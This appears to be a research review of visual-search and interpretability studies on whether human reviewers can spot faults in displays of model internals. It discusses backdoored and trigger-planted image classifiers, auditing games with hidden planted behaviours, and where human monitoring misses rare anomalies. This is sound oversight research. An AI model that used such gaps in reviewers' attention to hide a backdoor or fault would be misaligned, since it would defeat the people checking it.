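If the ordinary marks all look alike, people find an odd one only slightly more slowly when they don't know how it will differ. Muller, Heller and Ziegler studied searches for a single odd item when people either knew or didn't know the dimension, such as colour, in which it would differ. Earlier work had found that adding more items didn't increase search time in either case, and that not knowing the dimension only added a fixed delay. The delay remained even when people just had to report whether any item differed from the rest. A reviewer should therefore quickly notice a red cell in a pale blue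 heat map, even if they weren't expecting red.

An anomaly that people were not told to look for is much harder to find when a display contains many kinds of ordinary mark, as most displays of model internals do. In *How Capacity Limits of Attention Influence Information Visualization Effectiveness*, Haroz and Whitney (2012) gave people three tasks: decide whether a specified target was on the screen, find an item that differed from all the others, and judge how many categories of item there were. They varied the layout, the variety of items, and whether the items differed in colour or in motion.

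*The relation between visualization size, grouping, and user performance* (Gramazio, Schloss and Laidlaw, 2014) summarises Haroz and Whitney's results for colour displays, which were grids of squares. People found targets faster when the squares were grouped by colour than when the colours were scattered. In grouped grids, adding more colours made little difference. In scattered grids, more colours slowed people slightly if they knew the target and substantially if they didn't. This makes sense if people who know the target can ignore every other colour, while people who don't have to check whether each colour occurs only once. Haroz and Whitney conclude that the limits of attention particularly affect people's ability to detect unexpected information.

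Grouping seems to matter more as displays get larger. Gramazio and colleagues asked 15 people to find a purple square in grids of 36 to 196 squares. Larger grids took longer to search when the four other colours were mixed, but grid size hardly affected search time when each of those colours filled its own quarter of the grid. The participants always knew the target was purple, so someone looking for an unknown target would probably depend on grouping even more.

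Grouping doesn't help people notice a mark that is odd only in its own group. *Four types of ensemble coding in data visualizations* (Szafir, Haroz and colleagues, 2016) reports that people in the 2012 experiments detected an item if it was unique in the whole display, and that being unique among its neighbours mattered surprisingly little. Sorting a heat map's cells by layer may therefore not expose an activation that is unusual only for its own layer, so showing one layer at a time would be safer.

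### Outliers among several colours and shapes

Giovannangeli, Giot and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of the Numbers of Colors and Shapes on Outlier Detection*, tested a task closer to a reviewer's. People saw an 8-by-8 grid of coloured shapes and had 30 seconds to click on the outlier, the only item without a duplicate. They didn't know what colour or shape it would be, or whether it would be unique in colour, shape, both, or only the combination of the two. The researchers analysed results from 21 people, who each saw 44 grids.

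| What made the outlier unique | Grids failed | Average time for those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Both its colour and its shape | 0% | Under 3 s |
| Its colour | 6.5% | 4.5 s |
| Its shape | 8.7% | 5.5 s |
| Only the combination | 41.1% | 15.5 s |

The old division between feature search and conjunction search predicts these results well, although it predicts poorly how fast people find a known target. People looking for an unknown combination have no known colour or shape to guide them. Most participants said they first looked for anything that popped out and, if nothing did, took one colour at a time and checked whether each shape in that colour appeared twice.

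This strategy usually worked if people had time to finish it. They attempted 231 grids with a conjunction outlier and ran out of time on 86. Of the 145 they answered, they got only 9 wrong. A reviewer without a time limit might therefore find most anomalies of this kind. But the participants had a reason to keep looking, because they knew that every grid contained exactly one outlier. A reviewer who doesn't know this and has found nothing after 30 seconds may reasonably decide that nothing is there.

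People also failed more often when grids had more colours or shapes. When colour alone set the outlier apart, they failed on less than 3 percent of grids with up to five colours, but on 29 percent of those with seven. When shape alone set it apart, they never failed with two or three shapes, but failed on 32 percent of grids with five. The number of shapes did not affect the search for an odd colour, nor did the number of colours affect the search for an odd shape. When only the combination of colour and shape set the outlier apart, the failure rate was 11 percent with two colours and over 42 percent with four or more. Giving each of seven groups of nodes its own colour may therefore make an odd colour hard to find, and an odd combination even harder.

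Nobody missed the outlier when it was unique in both colour and shape, so a designer might mark a suspicious node in both ways. Waldner and colleagues found that a dot was harder to notice when they split a fixed amount of emphasis between two visual channels, but splitting it weakened the signal in each channel, whereas these outliers contrasted fully in both.

### Relations that people overlook

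All of these outliers looked different from the other items. Marks that each look ordinary may also make no sense together. *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph* (Boger and Franconeri, 2024) tested whether people notice such faults in very simple bar graphs. The four bars in one graph showed the heights of two children at ages 10 and 12. One child, River, was shorter at 12 than at 10.

People looked for 15 seconds at a bar graph that contained an improbable pattern, and tried to remember at least two interesting patterns. The researchers then asked them whether anything hadn't made sense, and finally whether they had noticed the improbable pattern. Some people saw the two relevant bars next to each other, and others saw the same values with those bars further apart.

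| Improbable pattern | Missed with bars apart | Missed with bars together |
|---|---|---|
| A phone battery lasts longer on a more demanding call | 58% | 32% |
| A larger meal has fewer calories | 54% | 24% |
| A child shrinks (six bars) | 46% | 13% |
| A child shrinks (four bars) | 44% | 0% |

Everyone knows that children don't shrink, and four bars are few enough to remember. Boger and Franconeri argue that the difficulty lies in the comparisons, because people may be able to judge only one relation at a time and then have to connect it to the labels and their meaning. With n values there are

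n(n − 1)/2

pairs to compare, or 6 for four bars. An attribution graph pruned to 55 nodes has 1,485 pairs. Its arrows tell the reviewer which pairs to consider, but the reviewer still has to read the labels at both ends and decide whether one should influence the other. An arrow from a customer's name to a loan decision looks like any other arrow until someone does that.

Placing the bars together reduced the misses in every case, so designers can reduce misses by placing values that should match next to each other. For example, a display could show each activation beside the same activation from an earlier version of the model. But someone has to choose these comparisons in advance, and the layout may hide anomalies in comparisons nobody chose.

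### Gorillas in scans and data

People can also miss something large and strange because they are busy looking for something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In its best-known demonstration, by Simons and Chabris, about half of the viewers counting basketball passes in a video did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene.

In an experiment described in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) had 24 experienced radiologists search five CT scans of the chest for lung nodules, which are small growths that can be cancerous. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and about ten nodules. In the last scan, a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. According to *The invisible 800-pound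 gorilla*, none of the novices who did the same task noticed the gorilla, so medical training didn't cause the problem.

The gorilla was dark and the nodules were bright, so radiologists looking for bright spots may have been ignoring anything dark. Boger and Franconeri describe a similar 2021 result with a scatter plot of blue crosses and green circles. When people had to attend to the crosses, 93 percent failed to notice that the circles formed a dinosaur if the plot was shown for one second, and 61 percent missed it if the plot was shown for 2.5 seconds. A reviewer checking a heat map for red cells could likewise overlook a strange pattern in the blue ones.

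*Inattentional blindness in medicine* notes that radiologists who spot one abnormality in an image can become less likely to notice others. A massive activation might similarly distract a reviewer from other anomalies, since it is conspicuous and usually harmless.

In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students invented data on the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took on one day. Plotting steps against body mass index produced a picture of a gorilla waving. One group of students had to test three specific hypotheses, such as whether men and women took different numbers of steps, and say what else they could conclude. The other group only had to say what they concluded.

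Students without a hypothesis had 4.8 times the odds of discovering the gorilla, although the comparison included only 33 students. The radiologists missed a gorilla that was in front of them, whereas many of the students with hypotheses never plotted the data, because they could answer the questions without a plot. Similarly, a reviewer of model internals who has a deception score to check might read the score and never open the display. Software could reduce this risk by showing some plots by default.

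In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) object to both experiments. They argue that nobody can look at data without some expectation, and that missing an irrelevant gorilla is no more a scientific failure than a meteorologist missing a gorilla-shaped cloud. They add that radiologists told to look for something unusual would presumably have found the gorilla. In their reply, *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher defend their experiment as a test of whether a specific assignment keeps people from seeing what else is in their data.

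Felin and colleagues are probably right about the instruction, so it would be worth having reviewers make a separate pass just to look for anything odd. But the instruction would help less with model internals than with a lung scan, because reviewers may find most activation patterns unfamiliar, whereas everyone recognises a gorilla and knows it doesn't belong in a lung.

### Why people miss rare targets

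Reviewers will probably see far more normal displays than faulty ones, which may also make them miss more faults. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in simulated airport baggage screening. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misses rose from 7 to 30 percent when the prevalence of targets fell from 50 to 1 percent. Most of the search experiments in the earlier sections had targets in half of the displays, so their error rates may be much lower than those of a reviewer who rarely sees a fault.

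Later experiments found the same effect even when the target pops out, as a horizontal line does among vertical ones. People who have just answered "no" a hundred times may do so again before they notice the line. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) reports that some of the effect can come from a habit of giving the "absent" response too quickly.

Experts, too, are more likely to miss an anomaly when anomalies are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped breast X-rays into radiologists' normal work, where cancer is rare, and also showed them the same cases in a set where cancer was common. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers during normal work and 12 percent in the set where cancer was common.

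People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target if that kind is rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players detected items that appeared in more than 1 percent of searches 92 percent of the time, but detected 30 items that each appeared in less than 0.15 percent of searches only 27 percent of the time. A reviewer could similarly miss most examples of each rare kind of fault in AI models, even if faults overall were fairly common.

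Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer an explanation for why people miss rare targets. Sixty people searched for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays, with a target in either 10 or 50 percent of them. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. The finding depends on how honestly and accurately people reported their own thoughts.

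### What reduces the misses

Many obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect fail, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Showing people which parts of the display they hadn't looked at didn't make them search more thoroughly. Splitting the display into two halves, shown one after the other, didn't help, and making people wait before they answered didn't remove the effect. Having two people search has produced mixed results.

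The best-supported remedy is to show people more targets. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T among Ls, with a target in 10 percent of 250 displays. In another round, the researchers added 50 displays whose contents they knew and gave the students feedback after each one. With the extra displays, the students found more of the targets in the other displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. They also took slightly longer to answer that there was no target, 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76.

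Airports in many countries project images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. A review team could similarly mix displays of models with planted faults into its queue. Becker and colleagues tested added displays in a search for two targets, a T and an O, and found that the benefit for each target depended on how often it appeared in those displays. Eye tracking suggested that the added targets steered attention towards similar items without making people inspect more of the display. Planted faults would therefore help reviewers find faults that look like the planted ones, but might do little to help them find unfamiliar ones.

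Other evidence on this remedy is less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that when Wolfe and colleagues tried a similar method, it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted known cases detected no more cancers than screening by two people. Rewards may also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but prevalence had a stronger effect than reward.

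### When most alarms are false

Rarity also makes most alarms false, as in the example of radiologists relying on a half-second glimpse. If a share p of displays is anomalous, reviewers catch a share h of those, and they raise false alarms on a share f of normal displays, then the share of alarms that are right is

p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose that 1 display in 1,000 is anomalous, and that reviewers catch 70 percent of anomalies and raise false alarms on 5 percent of normal displays. In 100,000 displays, they would catch 70 of the 100 anomalies and flag 4,995 of the 99,900 normal displays, so only about 1.4 percent of their 5,065 alarms would be correct. If each alarm took two hours to investigate, as analyzing an attribution graph can, the team would spend about 145 hours for every anomaly it confirmed.

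For half of the alarms to be right, the reviewers would have to cut false alarms from 5 percent to 0.07 percent without missing any more anomalies. People usually miss more when they raise fewer false alarms. If more cautious reviewers raised false alarms on 1 percent of normal displays but caught only 27 percent of the anomalies, the same share of very rare items that the players caught, 2.6 percent of their alarms would be right.

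### Hiding the real display in a line-up

Statisticians can use a line-up test, which Buja and colleagues proposed in 2009, to measure how easily people see patterns that aren't there. A viewer sees perhaps 20 plots. One shows the real data, and the other 19 are decoys that show what the data would look like if nothing unusual were going on. The viewer, who doesn't know which plot is real, picks the one that looks most different. If the real data contain nothing unusual, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot.

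For model internals, the decoys could be displays that a team has already checked, from the same model on comparable prompts. They would give the reviewer a baseline, which a single heat map does not. A reviewer who tends to see something suspicious in any heat map would also raise fewer false alarms, because most of their picks would land on decoys. The decoys have to match the real display in everything except the possible fault. If the real prompt were in French and the others in English, reviewers might pick its display because of the language.

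A line-up might also reduce the misses that come with rare targets. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to choose the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. This eliminated the effect of rarity. The method isn't practical for baggage screening, because people would pick something out of every harmless bag. Reviewers also have to pick something from every line-up, but picking a decoy does no harm.

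A line-up of 20 has a 5 percent false alarm rate, the same as in the example above, so if it were the only check, still only 1.4 percent of alarms would be right. It works better as a follow-up. If reviewers put every flagged display through a line-up and again catch 70 percent of the anomalies, 16 percent of the remaining alarms are right. A second line-up raises that to 73 percent, but only about a third of the original anomalies would be caught at all three checks.

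These figures optimistically assume that each check is independent, but a normal display that happens to look strange will keep looking strange. Suppose reviewers always pick the most unusual display. If three reviewers see the same 20 displays, they will all make the same choice, and the chance that they all wrongly pick the real one is still 5 percent. If each sees a different set of 19 decoys, all three will pick the real display only if it looks stranger than all 57 decoys, which happens 1 time in 58, or 1.7 percent. If they were guessing independently, the chance would be 1 in 8,000. A team should therefore use new decoys for each reviewer, but shouldn't treat three matching answers as independent evidence.

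A line-up can't reveal a fault that the display hides. Analysts often glance at a chart to check that their data are sound, but Correll and colleagues (2018), in *Looks Good To Me*, found that common charts can seem to summarise data well while hiding serious flaws, such as missing values or an extra cluster. Whether a flaw showed up depended on settings that analysts often leave at their defaults, such as the width of a histogram's bars or the opacity of plotted dots. The colour scale of a heat map could also hide a fault. A designer can check for this by putting a display with a known fault among 19 normal ones. If people pick it only about 1 time in 20, as they would by guessing, the display doesn't let them see that fault.

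## What people found when they looked for planted faults

If people can't pick out the display of a model with a known fault, the display may contain no trace of the fault, or they may be overlooking it. Training the reviewers would help only in the second case. Researchers have studied both possibilities by planting faults in models, mostly image classifiers, and most of this work was done before 2025.

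### Whether the picture changes when the model is faulty

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested whether pictures of a faulty model's internals differ from pictures of a normal model's. They used 12 normal versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, which differed only in the random seed used for training, and 24 faulty versions. Ten of the faulty models were trained in unusual ways, such as on noisy images, and nearly all of these did worse than the normal models on ordinary photographs. Most of the other 14 did well on ordinary photographs and badly only on particular ones. Of these 14, six had backdoors, four relied to varying degrees on a class number printed in the corner of the image, three were each trained without one class of object, such as backpacks, and one was trained on photographs with blurred faces.

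Four of the five kinds of picture were attribution maps, which shade the parts of a photograph that mattered most to the model's answer. The other kind, called a caricature, is a synthetic image that exaggerates what one layer of the model responds to in a photograph. For each photograph, the anomaly score was

A = (average distance from the model's picture to the 12 normal pictures) / (average distance between the normal pictures)

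Denain and Steinhardt measured the distances with a program whose similarity ratings agree well with people's. They averaged the scores over 50 ordinary photographs and counted a fault as detected if the faulty model's average was higher than every normal model's. The table shows how many faulty models each method detected. A fifth method, Guided Grad-CAM, gave the same results as Grad-CAM.

| Planted fault | Models | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
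|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual training that mostly lowers accuracy | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Reliance on a printed number | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training on blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pictures worked best on the models in the top row, but a routine accuracy test would have exposed nearly all of those anyway. No method exposed the models with a missing class. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that leaving out one class barely changes what a model learns, since most classes share the same features.

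The backdoor results show that a display's usefulness can depend on the input. With ordinary photographs, Integrated Gradients exposed only one of the six backdoored models. When the researchers added the trigger to some photographs, the Integrated Gradients anomaly scores separated those from ordinary ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.99, but a reviewer who doesn't know the trigger has no such photographs to look at. Caricatures exposed all six models with ordinary photographs, but at most layers they gave little help in identifying which photographs contained the trigger.

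Denain and Steinhardt made their tests easy on purpose. Real models differ in far more than their random seeds, and half of the backdoors came from altering 30 to 50 percent of the training images. A method that fails here is therefore unlikely to do better in practice. The zeros in the table could change with the network used to measure distance, since Guided Backpropagation detected one of the three models with a missing class when the researchers used a different one. The scores also don't measure what a person would notice, because a program made all the comparisons.

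Attribution maps did worse when there was no normal model to compare them with. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 attribution methods on photographs that contained a small trigger patch, and measured how closely the shading matched the patch's position. Most methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the photograph at a time and records how the output changes, beat it consistently. The two studies used different faults and measures, so the comparison is rough. But a trigger may well change a map without being its most brightly shaded part, and a reviewer with a single map couldn't see that change.

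### How firmly an attribution graph is fixed

A display can also contain an oddity that has little to do with the model. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines sparse autoencoders that keep a fixed number of model features for each token, such as the 16 with the highest scores out of 32,768, and set the rest to zero. Suppose the 16th feature scores 1.00 and the 17th scores 0.99. The graph has a node for the 16th but not for the 17th. If the 17th feature's score rose by 0.02, the 16th feature's node would vanish and the 17th's would appear at nearly full strength.

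Swaps like this were common in two small open language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. When Li switched off one model feature at a time, the next layer's selection of features changed in 74 to 89 percent of cases. A standard attribution graph can't predict these swaps because it holds the selected features fixed. On a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is as bad as predicting no change, its median error was 0.739 for one pair of layers in Pythia-70M. When Li used the same graph to predict every feature's score and then selected the features again, the error fell to 0.121.

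The graph also depends on the training run that produced the autoencoder. Li trained autoencoders on the same layers of the same model from different random starting points and tried to reconstruct one run's graph from another's. The reconstruction captured 85 percent of the graph when it included all of the other run's features, but 47 percent when it included only the features selected in that run. Adding back the 10 percent of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered nearly three-quarters of the difference.

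A reviewer comparing two graphs could therefore see a node appear or disappear even though the model is the same. Before treating such a node as a fault, the reviewer could check whether it also appears with a second autoencoder. A designer could help by giving nodes near the cutoff a pale outline and showing the features that just missed it.

The swaps may affect the model less than the graph. Li also tested how well the predicted features accounted for changes in the model's preference for a verb that agrees with its subject. The standard graph's predictions had an average error of 0.146, while the predictions with a new selection had an error of 0.285, worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change. The problem also depends on the type of autoencoder. Features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73 to 84 percent of the change in the autoencoders that keep a fixed number of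 features, but only 5 percent in one that keeps every positive score. Li didn't test the transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues use for their graphs.

### Whether people recognised the trigger

Casper and colleagues also ran the largest test in which people looked for planted faults. They planted 12 in a ResNet-50, each of which made the model give a particular wrong answer. Four were triggered by a small patch, such as a smiley face that made the model answer "bullfrog". Four were triggered by a style applied to the whole photograph, such as the pattern of a jaguar's coat. The other four were triggered by a real object in the photograph, such as a fork, which might make the model answer "cicada".

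The researchers used nine methods to generate pictures that might reveal the triggers. For each method, 100 people saw ten pictures per fault and chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together. Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

No single method let people succeed more than half the time, and the best reached 49 percent. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. If a share r of people recognised the trigger and the rest guessed at random, then

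r + (1 − r)/8 = 0.49

which gives r ≈ 0.42. People who saw all the pictures together did best, although not by a statistically significant margin. None of the methods worked reliably for the style triggers.

Pictures of units inside the network helped people less than pictures of the output unit for the wrong answer. Casper and colleagues suggest that several inner units recognise a trigger together, and that the pictures of each one also contain unrelated, distracting material. The superposition argument implies the same difficulty. Given the same choices, people did better than CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text.

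This was much easier than a real review. The participants didn't have to decide whether the model had a fault, and the correct choice was always among the options. They also saw pictures only for the answer that the fault produced. The model can give 1,000 answers, so at ten pictures per answer, a reviewer who didn't know which one was affected would have 10,000 pictures to inspect. Four of the faults depended on a combination, such as a green star that made the model mistake wallets, but not other objects, for orangutans. But the researchers set the methods to start from the relevant kind of object, so nobody had to discover the combination.

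In a competition the following year, one team beat the 49 percent record by improving an earlier method for generating pictures, according to Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. Entrants also tried to identify four secret triggers, all real objects (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), using any method they liked. Two of the five entries found all four.

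One of the two successful entries used words instead of pictures, listing for each wrong answer the concepts that affected the faulty model much more than a normal one. Its success supports the case for computing the difference from a baseline before showing anything to a person. By the end of the competition, people could find all the patches and objects with the methods researchers had developed, but they still could not find the style triggers.

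### Whether people can tell what a unit responds to

A reviewer has to know how a unit or model feature normally behaves to notice that it is behaving oddly. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people can learn this from pictures. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine image models. On each trial, a participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

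People were right about 80 percent of the time when the example pictures were real photographs, while guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. Synthetic pictures designed to activate the unit helped less in every model. Newer and larger models were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

The 80 percent figure applies only to extreme cases, because the two new photographs were those that activated the unit most and least in a large collection. When the researchers repeated the test on two of the models with slightly less extreme photographs, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to guessing. A reviewer shown a page of strongly activating examples may therefore have little idea what a unit does on ordinary input, and little basis for calling an ordinary-sized activation odd.

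Single units may be the wrong thing to show. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for directions that combine several units. The images that most strongly activated these directions resembled one another more than the images for single units did. They measured resemblance with a program, partly because human tests like Zimmermann and colleagues' are expensive. The program matched human answers only moderately well, and only for a network's early layers.

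Sparse autoencoders have since become a common way to find such directions. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested people on two features from an autoencoder trained on the activations of an image model. One feature responded to tree branches and the other to water. People first saw five photographs, each divided into 16 squares with the activation in each square marked as low, medium or high, and described what the feature responded to. They then predicted the activations in ten more photographs. Of the 21 participants, 16 gave usable answers.

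Most people correctly identified the two features as branches and water, but predicting the activations was harder. The correlation between their predictions and the true values averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. Google's Gemma scored 0.66 and 0.88, although it was given captions of the squares instead of the photographs. People had beaten CLIP in 2023, so AI has apparently overtaken them at this kind of task, but two features are too few to establish that in general.

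Six of the photographs didn't activate the model feature at all. Seven of the 16 people correctly marked at least five of these as inactive, while the other nine saw activity in two or more. The seven had written more detailed descriptions of the feature beforehand. A vague label, even a broadly correct one, may therefore lead a reviewer to raise false alarms.

The survey took 25 minutes on average. At that rate, covering all 12,288 entries in the autoencoder's dictionary would take one person more than 2,500 hours. A reviewer who only needed to name each entry would work faster.

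### An odd combination that people overlooked

The closest experiment to a search for a joint anomaly in a model's internals used a very simple model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that multiplied properties of each apartment, such as its floor area, by fixed weights and added up the results. The model used two properties for some people and eight for others. Within each group, only some people saw the weights. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices.

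The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The combination was unusual, though each number was ordinary, and the formula priced these apartments much too high. People who could see the formula's weights corrected the mistake less than people who couldn't. The researchers had thought the opposite at least as likely, since someone who understands a model should be better able to spot its errors.

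Two later experiments suggest that the extra information had distracted people from the odd combination. In one, people estimated each price themselves before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, some people saw a line of text pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

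These results favour displays that flag an anomaly over displays that only include the information needed to work it out. They also suggest a simple precaution: having reviewers write down what they expect before they open a display. But the experiment doesn't show that a coloured mark would work as well as a sentence that points out the problem, because the sentence leaves nothing to search for. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also measured price estimates instead of search times, and a formula with eight weights is far easier to understand than a neural network.

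### The missing experiment

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly tested interpretability tools with AI agents instead of people. In an "auditing game", they plant a hidden behaviour in a model and measure how much a tool helps an agent find it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results can vary greatly with how researchers trained the behaviour into the model, and that tools which find planted behaviours may not find natural ones. These games also provide no evidence about what people can spot by eye. Most evidence about people reading pictures of model internals still comes from image classifiers, but many reviewers now work with language models.

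None of the tests with people measured search as Treisman and Gelade did. Participants had to recognise a trigger, predict an activation or correct a price, but they didn't have to answer within a second or two. Zimmermann and colleagues recorded how long people took, but every trial had 18 example pictures and two new ones, so their data can't show how search time grows with the number of items. In the tests of planted triggers, every question involved a fault, so the results can't show how often people would raise a false alarm about a normal model.

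No published experiment appears to have varied the number of items, or the number of visual features that distinguish the target, on a real display of a neural network's internals. The search slopes for letters and coloured bars are still the best available guide to how long such a search would take.

The experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could plant a fault that makes one node of an attribution graph abnormal, and prune the graphs to 50, 100 or 200 nodes. Some people would see the abnormal node in a colour of its own, and others would see it as an odd combination of colour and size. Half of the graphs would have no fault. If the slopes from Treisman and Gelade's first experiment held, going from 50 to 200 nodes would add

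150 × 3.1 ≈ 470 milliseconds

to the search for the odd colour, and

150 × 28.7 ≈ 4,300 milliseconds

to the search for the odd combination. A difference that large should be easy to detect even with a few dozen people. A further group could look at the same graphs without being told what a fault looks like, and after each answer the researchers could ask them to explain what was wrong with the node they chose. That would separate the time people need to find an odd node from the time they need to understand it.
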